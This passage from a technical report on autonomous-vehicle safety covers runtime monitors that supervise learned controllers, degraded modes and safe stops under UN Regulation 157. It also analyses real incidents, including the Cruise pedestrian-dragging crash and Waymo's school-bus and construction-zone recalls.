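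In one simulation, three F-16 aircraft flew towards the same point. Neural networks designed to keep two aircraft apart let a pair come within 175 feet. With the monitor, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet, against a required 1,500. With 15 aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, so a one-foot position error could have broken the requirement. The aircraft would still have been well beyond the usual 500-foot threshold for a near miss, but that margin came from the designers' choice of 1,500 feet, not from the theorem.

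### When the vehicle model is wrong

All these methods predict motion with a model, so they can switch too late if the model is wrong. Suppose the monitor assumes the car can brake at 6 m/s², but a wet road reduces this to 4 m/s². If the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the fallback controller takes over 21.75 metres from an obstacle, as the rule allows in the worst case, the car hits the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s.

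Designers usually respond by including the uncertainty in the prediction. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots by replacing each predicted path with a set of paths that allowed for sensor errors or disturbances. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. For the car, a designer could assume braking of only 4 m/s² and a distance error of up to 1 metre. If obstacles are detected at 20 metres, these assumptions would lower the speed limit from 13.8 to 11.2 m/s, even on dry roads.

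Jäger and colleagues measured the effects of omissions from the model on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated recoverable sets in advance for different ranges of path curvature, which took about 100 minutes for each fallback controller. As the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and uses only the sets for that range. This gives the learned controller more freedom than a single set covering every curve would.

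In theory, predicting one control period (0.05 seconds) ahead is enough to switch to the trusted controller in time. The researchers tested this by reversing the normal controller's steering. The table gives the largest deviation from the path in metres. The paths were circular in the physics simulation and on the real robot, and random in the idealised simulation.

| Prediction | Idealised simulation | Physics simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
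|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.22 | 2.31 |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.47 | 0.68 |

In the idealised simulation, which used the same equations as the proof, the robot stayed within the limit in all 4,000 runs. With the same prediction time, the real robot strayed more than 11 metres. A prediction time of 0.75 seconds kept the real robot within the limit, but the researchers found that value by experiment, so it is a safety factor for this robot and these tests. They suggest including wheel slip and delays in the advance calculation, which could replace the tuning with a proof.

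The monitor could also choose between two fallback controllers, a slower one with a larger recoverable set and a faster one that usually recovers sooner. It lets the normal controller continue if either fallback could recover from the predicted situation. During a recovery, it may switch to the faster fallback but not back, which prevents repeated switching between the two. In the idealised simulation, the robot strayed an average of 0.44 metres before a takeover with both fallbacks available, compared with 0.41 metres with only the slower one.

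But adding the second fallback controller also created a new way to fail. When the monitor predicted 0.5 seconds ahead, either fallback controller alone kept the real robot within the 1-metre limit, but with both available the robot exceeded it on two of the three circular paths. The violations occurred when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback controller.

Jäger and colleagues then tested a network trained to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an urban track with a 0.6-second prediction horizon, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path and needed about one brief takeover per run. These figures exclude the start and end of the track, where jumps in the planned path caused takeovers. Three runs are too few to show how the design handles rare errors. In the circular-path tests, the monitor took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, well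 within the 50-millisecond control period.

### When the monitor has the same blind spot

The braking rule needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. A monitor that takes this distance from the learned detector will miss whatever the detector misses, as Autoware's trajectory validator does. Desai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a trusted estimate of the drone's position and a complete map of obstacles.

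In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at four fatal crashes under automated control with public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect an obstacle in the vehicle's path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and so ignored the person. Bansal and colleagues caution that these perception errors did not necessarily cause the crashes.

Their solution is a second obstacle detector that involves no learning. Like Autoware's emergency stops, it can work without identifying objects, so an algorithm that groups lidar points by their geometry is enough. Because the steps of this algorithm are explicit, Bansal and colleagues could work out when it is certain to detect an obstacle. If the obstacle has height *y* and is at distance *x*, the condition is

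*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*

where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. With hypothetical values of *a* = 0.004 and *b* = 0.02 metres, the algorithm would detect every obstacle at least 10 centimetres tall within 20 metres. That is the detection distance in the braking example, so the car would have to stay below 13.8 m/s. If the algorithm finds a dangerous obstacle that the network missed, the car brakes to a stop.

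The guarantee assumes that the sensors work, the data is up to date, and obstacles are stationary or moving away. It does not cover a cyclist who turns into the car's path 15 metres ahead. The design also ignores lanes, so it may stop the car unnecessarily for a vehicle parked beside its lane.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor use a learned lane detector's output to try to reduce these unnecessary stops. The car still brakes for an undetected obstacle in its own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane.

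Designers normally keep learned outputs out of the monitor. This paper allows a learned output that neither feeds into nor depends on the obstacle detector being monitored. It excludes outputs that feed into the detector because a single fault could then cause errors in both the detector and the monitor.

The researchers tested the design in simulation with an obstacle that the learned system failed to detect. They ran each design ten times for each obstacle position.

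| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in every run | Completed 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 1 run |
| Synergistic Simplex | Stopped safely in every run | Completed 7 runs |

A run ended when the car stopped, so a car that stopped for an obstacle in its lane could not complete the route. In a separate simulator, the monitor could send the obstacle's location to a planner, which could then change the car's route. The car completed 29 of 39 runs in that simulator.

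If the lane detector wrongly places an obstacle in the next lane, the car may just release the throttle in a situation where Perception Simplex would have braked. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes, and that neither design guarantees safety if lane detection fails.

When a lane fault and a missed obstacle occur together, a dangerous action is more likely under the newer design than under Perception Simplex. The paper describes the increase as marginal, but its formulas show that the increase depends on three probabilities and can be large. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that a lane fault alone leads to a dangerous action, *f*<sub>2</sub> the probability that a missed obstacle alone does, and *f*<sub>3</sub> the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. If both faults occur, the probability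 of a dangerous action is *f*<sub>1</sub> under Perception Simplex and *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*f*<sub>3</sub>(1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>) under the newer design. With hypothetical values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, it rises from 10% to about 50%.

The two faults may also occur together more often than they would by chance. In the driving simulation, one network detected both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so a disturbance in that data could corrupt both detections.

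A monitor can easily share a blind spot with the network it supervises, as happened in the rover that Nesti and colleagues built. Its monitor used lidar and ignored the camera because lighting affects images. The monitor stopped the rover when someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, and limited its speed when a simulated attacker doubled the network's commands. But the network steered using the same three lidar distances as the monitor, and the camera only read a code at the end of the corridor. The monitor could therefore correct a bad response to those distances but could not react to an obstacle missing from them. Zheng and colleagues warn of the same problem in systems built on large general-purpose models, where perception errors carry over into the scene description that later checks rely on.

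### When avoiding a crash is not enough

A monitor can enforce only what its designer has defined as safe. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty commands that could ruin its mission without causing a collision. Some skipped a required checkpoint, while others led into a restricted zone or used too much of the fuel budget.

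A conventional Simplex monitor detected none of these mission faults. The car completed 44% of 108 runs, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted progress through the mission raised this to 73%. In a smaller test with a learned controller, the success rate was 28% without a monitor, 25% with conventional Simplex and 75% with the mission monitor.

Looking further ahead also reduced the number of interventions. With one-step prediction, the fallback controller activated about 17 times per run and the car completed 52% of its missions. With four-step prediction, the controller activated about five times per run and the car completed 72%. Tsai and Hariri explain that the shorter predictions caused interventions to come too late.

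In all 30 runs that still failed with the mission monitor, the fallback controller activated but could not prevent the mission from failing. In 24 of them, the car also violated its basic driving-safety limits. The fallback controller only slowed the car and followed the lane. The monitor predicted where a faulty command would lead, but it did not check whether the fallback controller could recover from the situation in which it would take over.

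## Degraded modes and safe stops

A driverless car needs more fallbacks than slowing down and following the lane. In the hypothetical car, the sub-states of DEGRADED and STOPPED let it drive slowly, pull over, stop in its lane, or stand still until a person helps. The supervisor has to pick a response that deals with the hazard and uses only equipment that still works. Later, a person or a system has to decide whether the car may drive again.

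### A ladder of responses

The responses form a rough ladder, from restrictions that a passenger may never notice to a full stop.

| Response | What must still work | Hazard that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid certain roads or weather | Maps, position, weather data | Conditions can change during the trip |
| Drive slowly | Forward perception, steering, brakes | The car is still moving |
| Pull over | Perception on all sides, steering, brakes, and a free space | The manoeuvre itself crosses other people's paths |
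| Stop in lane | Forward perception, steering, brakes | Traffic from behind |
| Stop at once | Brakes, and enough steering to hold a course | Traffic from behind, with less warning |
| Wait for remote help | Radio link, cameras, a free operator | The car stays where it is |

A simple selection rule is to start at the top and take the first response that removes the danger and needs nothing that has failed. If the car loses its lidar but its cameras still cover the road ahead, driving slowly to a quiet street may be enough. If the rear radar fails as well, the car can't check for traffic before it crosses a lane, so it stops where it is instead of pulling over. If the main computer fails, the only thing left may be a brake controller that follows a stored path.

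A fault often disables equipment that the best response would need. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs that work with the equipment still available. One brings a car to a stop after a power blackout using only its wheel-speed sensors and a steering-angle sensor. Another plans the stop within the limited steering force left after the power steering fails. Others place imaginary obstacles in any area the sensors no longer cover, so the planner avoids it. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot instead duplicates the brakes and steering, which adds cost and weight.

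The review also defines what a fail-safe response has to achieve. If *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the car's situation at step *k*, there must be some finite step *K* such that

*x*<sub>*k*</sub> ∈ *X*<sub>safe</sub> for 0 ≤ *k* ≤ *K*, and *x*<sub>*k*</sub> ∈ *X*<sub>MRC</sub> for all *k* ≥ *K*

Here *X*<sub>safe</sub> contains the situations that count as safe under the present fault, and *X*<sub>MRC</sub> contains the minimal risk conditions. In words, the car must stay safe on the way to a minimal risk condition, reach it in finite time, and then remain in it. A recoverable set requires only that the car stay safe, so a car could meet that requirement by driving indefinitely.

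Zheng and colleagues criticise much of this work for assuming that the car detects a fault the moment it begins. Real faults can be gradual or ambiguous, as when a sensor drifts out of calibration, and the supervisor may then react late or chatter between modes. They also find that these designs rarely connect their mathematical stopping sets to the minimal risk conditions in regulations.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

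The most detailed international rules apply to automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on a motorway while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. These rules, UN Regulation 157, entered into force in January 2021 and have 57 parties, according to a treaty record (United Nations, 2020). The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), allows speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

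Manufacturers don't have to use a state machine, but the rules are easy to write as one.

| State | What ends it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Active | A failure, an approaching motorway exit, roadworks, or an unbuckled driver, for example | The system asks the driver to take over |
| Takeover request | The driver takes control | Off |
| Takeover request | At least 10 seconds without a response | Minimal risk manoeuvre |
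| Minimal risk manoeuvre | The driver takes control, or the car reaches standstill | Off |
| Emergency manoeuvre | The risk of an imminent collision has gone | The system continues to operate |

The system must escalate its takeover request within four seconds. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. During the manoeuvre, the vehicle should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on.

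These numbers determine how long a damaged system must keep driving. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². The system therefore has to keep steering, braking and sensing its surroundings for more than half a kilometre after the request begins. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must also begin the request early enough to stop before getting there.

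The car should stop wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances. That may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. Any system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. If the system detects nothing behind it in the next lane, it has to assume that a fast vehicle is just beyond the range of its rear sensors. On a road with a 130 km/h limit, the assumed vehicle is travelling at 160 km/h. Applying the regulation's figures for a move towards a slower lane, the distance to that vehicle must be at least

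0.4(*u* − *v*) + (*u* − *v*)² / (2 × 3.7) + 0.5*v*

where *u* is the assumed vehicle's speed and *v* is the car's own, both in metres per second. The first term is the other driver's reaction, the second is braking at 3.7 m/s², and the third is the gap that must remain.

To change lanes, the car needs a clear view of 58 metres behind it at 100 km/h and 124 metres at 60 km/h. A car whose dirty rear radar reaches only 80 metres could therefore change lanes at the higher speed but not at the lower one. A supervisor that slows the car before looking for a place to pull over may rule out the better stopping place.

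### Permission to drive again

Regulation 157 requires the system to switch off after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The car may not move without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the next engine start. An intermittent fault therefore can't make the car stop and set off repeatedly.

When a fully automated vehicle has no driver, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives certain powers to an operator, who may be on board or, where it is safe, elsewhere. While the vehicle is at a standstill, the operator may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator may ask the system to move the vehicle to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever equipment still works. The operator authorises these movements but never drives, and the software remains responsible for avoiding collisions.

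Newer UN rules, approved by the UN's vehicle-standards forum in June 2026, cover automated driving more generally. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Governments can write the global technical regulation into their own law, while UN Regulation 185 lets countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

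The new rules distinguish features that need a person ready to take over from features that don't. If no such person is available or the person fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. This term replaces "minimal risk condition", in which the word "minimal" was misleading.

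The rules give manufacturers much more freedom than Regulation 157 does. According to a committee report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they rely more on the company's safety management, its written safety argument and monitoring of vehicles in use than on tests with fixed pass marks. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that the requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. The vehicle could stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the motorway, or drive to the nearest parking space.

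That freedom suits vehicles with different equipment, but it makes bad stops harder to count. The engineering body SAE points out in a drafting proposal, *ADS* (2026), that manufacturers must report when a vehicle fails to reach the condition when it needs to. They don't have to report it as a failure if the vehicle reaches the condition in an unsafe place, partly because the regulation doesn't define an unsafe place, so the car that stopped on the railway tracks would count as a success. In a separate proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE argues that both kinds of feature must at least aim for a safe location when they leave their operational design domain.

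### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one legal and one technical, and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

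The pedestrian was crossing against the signal on the far side of a junction. She had passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there and knocked her back into the Cruise car's path.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
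| −0.25 | The Cruise car commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It reaches zero speed |
| 1.83 | It moves off to pull over |
| 3.8 | Its left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip puts it into a degraded mode |
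| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Without the degraded mode, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car's cameras and microphones within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

The learned components had made errors well before the collision. While the pedestrian was crossing the car's lane, the car kept accelerating because a learned predictor forecast that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The car then tracked her and the Nissan on paths consistent with a collision, but the system did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the car tracked her only intermittently. If the car had braked as soon as she re-entered its lane, it would not have touched her.

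The system finally braked because an unidentified object was in the road ahead, and it sensibly treated the object as a possible pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

### The wrong classification and the decision to move

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how a collision-detection subsystem chose whether the car should pull over or remain stationary after a collision, based on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. This choice works like a guard on the transition from a stopped state to a moving one, although that is an inference, since Cruise doesn't call this a state machine.

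The classification was wrong because the subsystem relied on tracking from just before the impact, when the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-side camera throughout, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. A mapping error also contributed to the decision to move.

Better perception would have prevented this manoeuvre, but the design also let the car act on its classification in a twentieth of a second, without confirmation from a person or a second sensor. Even if the classification had been correct, it would not have shown that it was safe to move, because a side impact can also leave someone beside or under a car. The system had just braked for a presumed vulnerable road user, and losing track of that object was not evidence that the person had left. If the supervisor had latched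 "possible person struck" until something cleared it, the car would have stayed still despite the wrong classification.

Koopman recommends that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone underneath. He also considers a brief wait for remote staff justified. In this case, waiting a few seconds would have given the remote staff pictures and sound before the car moved, and they did see the pedestrian on the bonnet and hear the bumps. But human confirmation can be wrong. Cruise's incident team first rated the event as minor, reportedly because the remote staff had described it as a "minor collision".

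Existing rules might not have prevented the movement either. Regulation 157 doesn't apply in California or on streets with pedestrians. It bans moving off after a minimal risk manoeuvre but allows a car to drive off automatically after an emergency manoeuvre. The Cruise car moved off after emergency braking, to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. A separate clause does require the car to respond appropriately to a collision, such as by stopping where national law demands it, and to ask the driver to take over. Autoware doesn't let an emergency stop change into a gentler manoeuvre. That rule would have kept the Cruise car still if it had also covered emergency braking.

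The wheel-slip trigger limited the harm, although nobody had designed it to detect trapped people. It responded to a mismatch between the wheels' motion and the car's, so it did not need to recognise a person. But the response was slow, as the degraded mode began two seconds after the wheel spun and then slowed the car to a stop over another three seconds, although its name implied an immediate stop.

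Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and updated the collision-detection subsystem. It said that a car with the update would have remained stationary in the same circumstances. The filing mentions no new requirement for a person to approve movement after a collision, so the published remedy addresses how the car classifies a collision more clearly than whether it should act on that classification without approval. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise would need about 30 million miles without such a collision to show by driving alone, with 95% confidence, that an updated fleet has fewer than one per 10 million miles.

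### Slowing down for a flood

A supervisor can also select the wrong response when perception works. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

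The filing doesn't give a cause or describe the decision logic, but slowing down was the wrong degraded response. Driving slowly helps with hazards that become less dangerous at low speed, such as poor visibility, but it doesn't reduce the depth of the water. Slowing down was also not a fail-safe response by the definition in Zheng and colleagues' review, because it didn't require the car to stop. The Cruise car did stop, but then moved again.

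Waymo's first remedy, at the top of the ladder, was to change its maps and weather controls on the day of the incident to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This does not require changing how the car reacts to water, but it depends on predicting where floods will occur and withdraws service from roads that may turn out to be dry. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and asked for an amended report.

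A planner could also prepare for both possibilities before it knows how deep the water is. Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive methods, which respond once the car has identified the problem, from proactive ones, which plan for several outcomes before then. A proactive planner builds a tree of possible futures whose branches share the same initial trajectory and separate only where the car expects to know which future is occurring.

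For the flood, one branch would continue through a shallow puddle and the other would stop before deep water. At 40 mph, stopping at 4 m/s² takes 40 metres, so the car must be able to judge the depth from at least that far away. If its sensors can judge depth only within 25 metres, the car must first slow to about 32 mph so that it can still stop before deep water. The method covers only the outcomes someone has put in the tree, and each extra possibility adds computation.

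### Waiting for an answer

Remote help depends on people who serve many cars at once. In December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that a surge of these requests delayed the answers.

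Suppose 20 operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait seven and a half minutes. This risk doesn't show up on an ordinary day, because cars normally have unrelated problems at different times. A power failure gives them all the same problem at once, and the stopped cars can then block one another.

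A timeout can limit the queue, but the right action when it expires depends on why the car requested help. At a dark signal, a car with healthy sensors can treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross when it is clear. After a collision, the person helping may be supplying information that the car lacks, and waiting longer doesn't make it safe to move without it. A single transition from "waiting for help" back to driving would work at the dark signal, but after a collision it would let the car move when it is unsafe, as in the Cruise crash.

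### When to stop at once

Stopping immediately requires the least working equipment, and once the car has stopped, its own speed can't make a later error worse. But other drivers may hit the stopped car, passengers may get out into traffic, and an ambulance may be unable to pass. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged a design that cleared the lane quickly. Braking can also cause a crash. Zheng and colleagues note that proofs of safe stopping often assume that other road users behave as modelled, for instance by obeying traffic rules.

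The risk that a stopped vehicle will be hit from behind depends heavily on the speed of traffic. A following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop from 25 mph, the limit on the street where the Cruise crash happened. From 130 km/h, the same driver needs about 160 metres.

After a collision, the comparison can be put as a rough inequality. Let *p* be the probability that moving would injure someone near or under the car, and *q* the probability that waiting for help would lead to an equally serious injury. Moving is safer only if

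*p* < *q*

Suppose a 30-second wait on a city street carries a one in 100,000 risk of injury. For moving to be safer, a car that has just hit an unidentified object would have to be more than 99.999% sure that moving would injure nobody, and a system that has lost track of the object can't be that sure. On an unlit motorway, the risk of waiting in a live lane might be one in 500, and the object is much more likely to be debris than a person, so pulling over could be safer. These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but for any plausible values the safest response depends on the road.

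A sensible default on city streets is therefore for the car to stay still after any collision until a person or an independent sensor has checked around and under it. After a fault without a collision, the car should usually keep moving to a better stopping place if the equipment needed to get there still works. The supervisor can apply these defaults only if it can identify the type of road. If the car has lost its position, the supervisor may be unable to distinguish a quiet street from a railway crossing before stopping.

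## Interactions between layers that the diagram does not show

Two sensible defaults can conflict. Suppose the hypothetical car has one rule that keeps it still after a collision and another that makes it clear the way for ambulances. If an ambulance pulls up behind it after a crash, the car can't follow both. If the ambulance rule takes priority, the car may drive over the injured person. Engineers call this a feature interaction, meaning behaviour that appears only when two functions, each acceptable alone, act together. The term comes from telephone engineering. When someone rang a busy line that had both call waiting and call forwarding, the exchange could not both sound a beep on the line and send the caller elsewhere.

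A supervisor with 20 rules has 190 pairs of rules that might interact (20 × 19 / 2), and a twenty-first rule adds 20 more. Most pairs are harmless because the two rules never apply at the same time. The harmful ones are hard to find in a state diagram because it shows which states an arrow connects, but not how a guard's input was computed, how old it is, or how the car's own motion affects it.

### The school-bus recall

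Texas, like other American states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and to stay stopped. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems because its cars sometimes stopped or began to stop for such a bus, then drove on while the bus's signals were still active. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo had already designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, when a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

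| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the bus retracts its stop arm |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rise in such events, find the behaviour and write a correction |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee decides to release the correction outside the normal schedule |
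| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
| 2 December | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) describes a media report from Atlanta that the agency acted on. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued down the bus's left side, past the extended stop arm.

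Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. In an email to Waymo, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, mentioned 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district alone. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a vehicle that passes a school bus isn't always cited and some of the incidents may have had another cause.

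After the update, a car should no longer prioritise getting out of another vehicle's way over staying still for a school bus with active signals. Waymo also made other, unspecified improvements to behaviour around school buses.

Waymo's architecture isn't public, and the filing mentions neither a state machine nor a learned component, but it describes a mechanism that a state machine could easily reproduce. The hypothetical car would have a state called "waiting for a school bus" and an arrow out of it with the guard "this car is blocking a priority vehicle". A change in the predictor that supplies the guard can make the car start leaving too early, even if nobody edits the state or the arrow.

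A state can also have several ways out. On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished the update, one of its cars stopped in Austin for a school bus that was picking up children. According to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

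That account does not involve the rule about blocking priority vehicles. A human answer apparently released the car from the same kind of wait, and changing that rule's priority would not necessarily affect how this happened. A designer could let the car move only if the assistant answers "No" and the car's own detector detects no stop arm. But the assistant could then no longer free a car whose detector has misclassified a parked delivery van as a school bus.

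### A new predictor behind an old guard

The school-bus fault began with a change to the prediction method, which may or may not have involved retraining a network. Retraining can cause the same kind of fault, and ordinary accuracy tests can miss it.

Suppose the team behind the hypothetical car tests an old and a new predictor on 100,000 recorded scenes. The old one misjudges another vehicle's intention in 5,000 scenes and the new one in 4,000, a fall of a fifth. But in the 200 scenes that contain a stopped school bus, the old predictor wrongly expects the bus to move off in 2 and the new one in 60. A guard that depends on this prediction now wrongly allows its transition 30 times as often at stopped school buses.

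The team can catch this by comparing guards as well as predictions. It runs both versions on the same recordings, evaluates every guard in the supervisor, and lists each scene where a guard's value differs between the two versions. Engineers can review a list of a few hundred scenes by hand, starting with guards that let a stationary car move. The method works only for situations in the recordings. It also can't show what would happen next with the new software, because the recording doesn't respond to the software's actions.

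Driving more miles before a release is a poor way to find such a fault. NHTSA put Waymo's operations at about two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles in the seven weeks when it received the 12 citations, or more than a million miles per citation. A test fleet that drove 100,000 miles with the August release would have had about an 8% chance of receiving even one. The events were probably more frequent than the citations, but cars still rarely encounter stopped school buses. A simulated test with a stopped school bus in every run would have had far more chances to reveal the fault, provided that its designers thought to include a reason for the car to move.

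### Competing rules

A school bus with its stop arm out gave the car a reason to stay and, once the predictions changed, a reason to go. A supervisor needs a way to settle such conflicts. One way is to set a priority between the transitions of inner and outer states. Planners often use numerical costs instead, which can make the ranking hard to see.

For example, a planner that assigns a penalty of 10 to passing close to a stalled lorry and 8 to entering a lane closed off by cones will choose the closed lane. Raising the closed-lane penalty to 100 keeps the car out, but if the penalty for a collision is 90, the planner will choose hitting the lorry over entering the lane. Braking behind the lorry is usually better than either, so the planner has to include that option and give it a sensible penalty. At high speed with little warning, an empty closed lane may still be the least bad choice,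 so no fixed ranking of lorry against cones is right in both cases.

Waymo described a problem of this kind in its recall of 3,871 driving systems in June 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". In six earlier events in Phoenix, cars failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them.

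Changing a priority does nothing for a car that hasn't recognised the construction zone, so Waymo's update addressed both causes. It improved recognition, moved construction zones up the ranking, and made a car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in one. The last change lets weak evidence trigger a mild response. Waymo updated the fleet between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway service on 25 June.

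Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 6 November, Waymo released an update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars drove into coned-off lanes on 9 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day, a car tried to use the shoulder to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police slow all the traffic behind them.

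California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway driving across the country. On 19 November, the company filed recall 26E086 for 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes. A rule for passing slow traffic could explain the roadblock incident, but the published accounts don't give a cause. They also don't establish whether priorities contributed to the autumn events, which may have been only recognition failures.

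*The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller, Olson and colleagues, 2008) documents a conflict of priorities in one of the first collisions between full-sized driverless cars. MIT's car, Talos, and Cornell's, Skynet, touched at low speed during the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, and the two teams later compared their logs. Skynet had been stopping and starting. Talos could not recognise a vehicle moving that slowly as a vehicle, so it drove around Skynet as if passing a fixed obstacle. Skynet moved off again as Talos was returning to the lane.

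Fletcher and colleagues trace the collision to several causes. Errors in matching sensor readings to objects had produced phantom obstacles, and neither car's software anticipated what the other car would do. The motion planning also gave too much weight to lane constraints and too little to the distance to the other vehicle. The teams worked this out afterwards from the recorded logs, but each had tested its car without the other's.

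### Loops through the vehicle's motion

Two layers can affect each other without exchanging any message, because both act on the same vehicle. Alice, the California Institute of Technology's car in the Urban Challenge, nearly crashed during the qualifying event for this reason. It had to turn left while merging into traffic, and it got stuck at a sharp corner, stuttering in the middle of the intersection. Wongpiromsarn, Mitra, Murray and colleagues (2009) explain the fault in *Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*:

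1. The path planner produced a sharp left turn while the car was moving slowly.
2. To protect the steering mechanism, the low-level controller limited how fast the steering could turn at low speed, so the car could not follow the path closely.
3. The car drifted away from the planned path.
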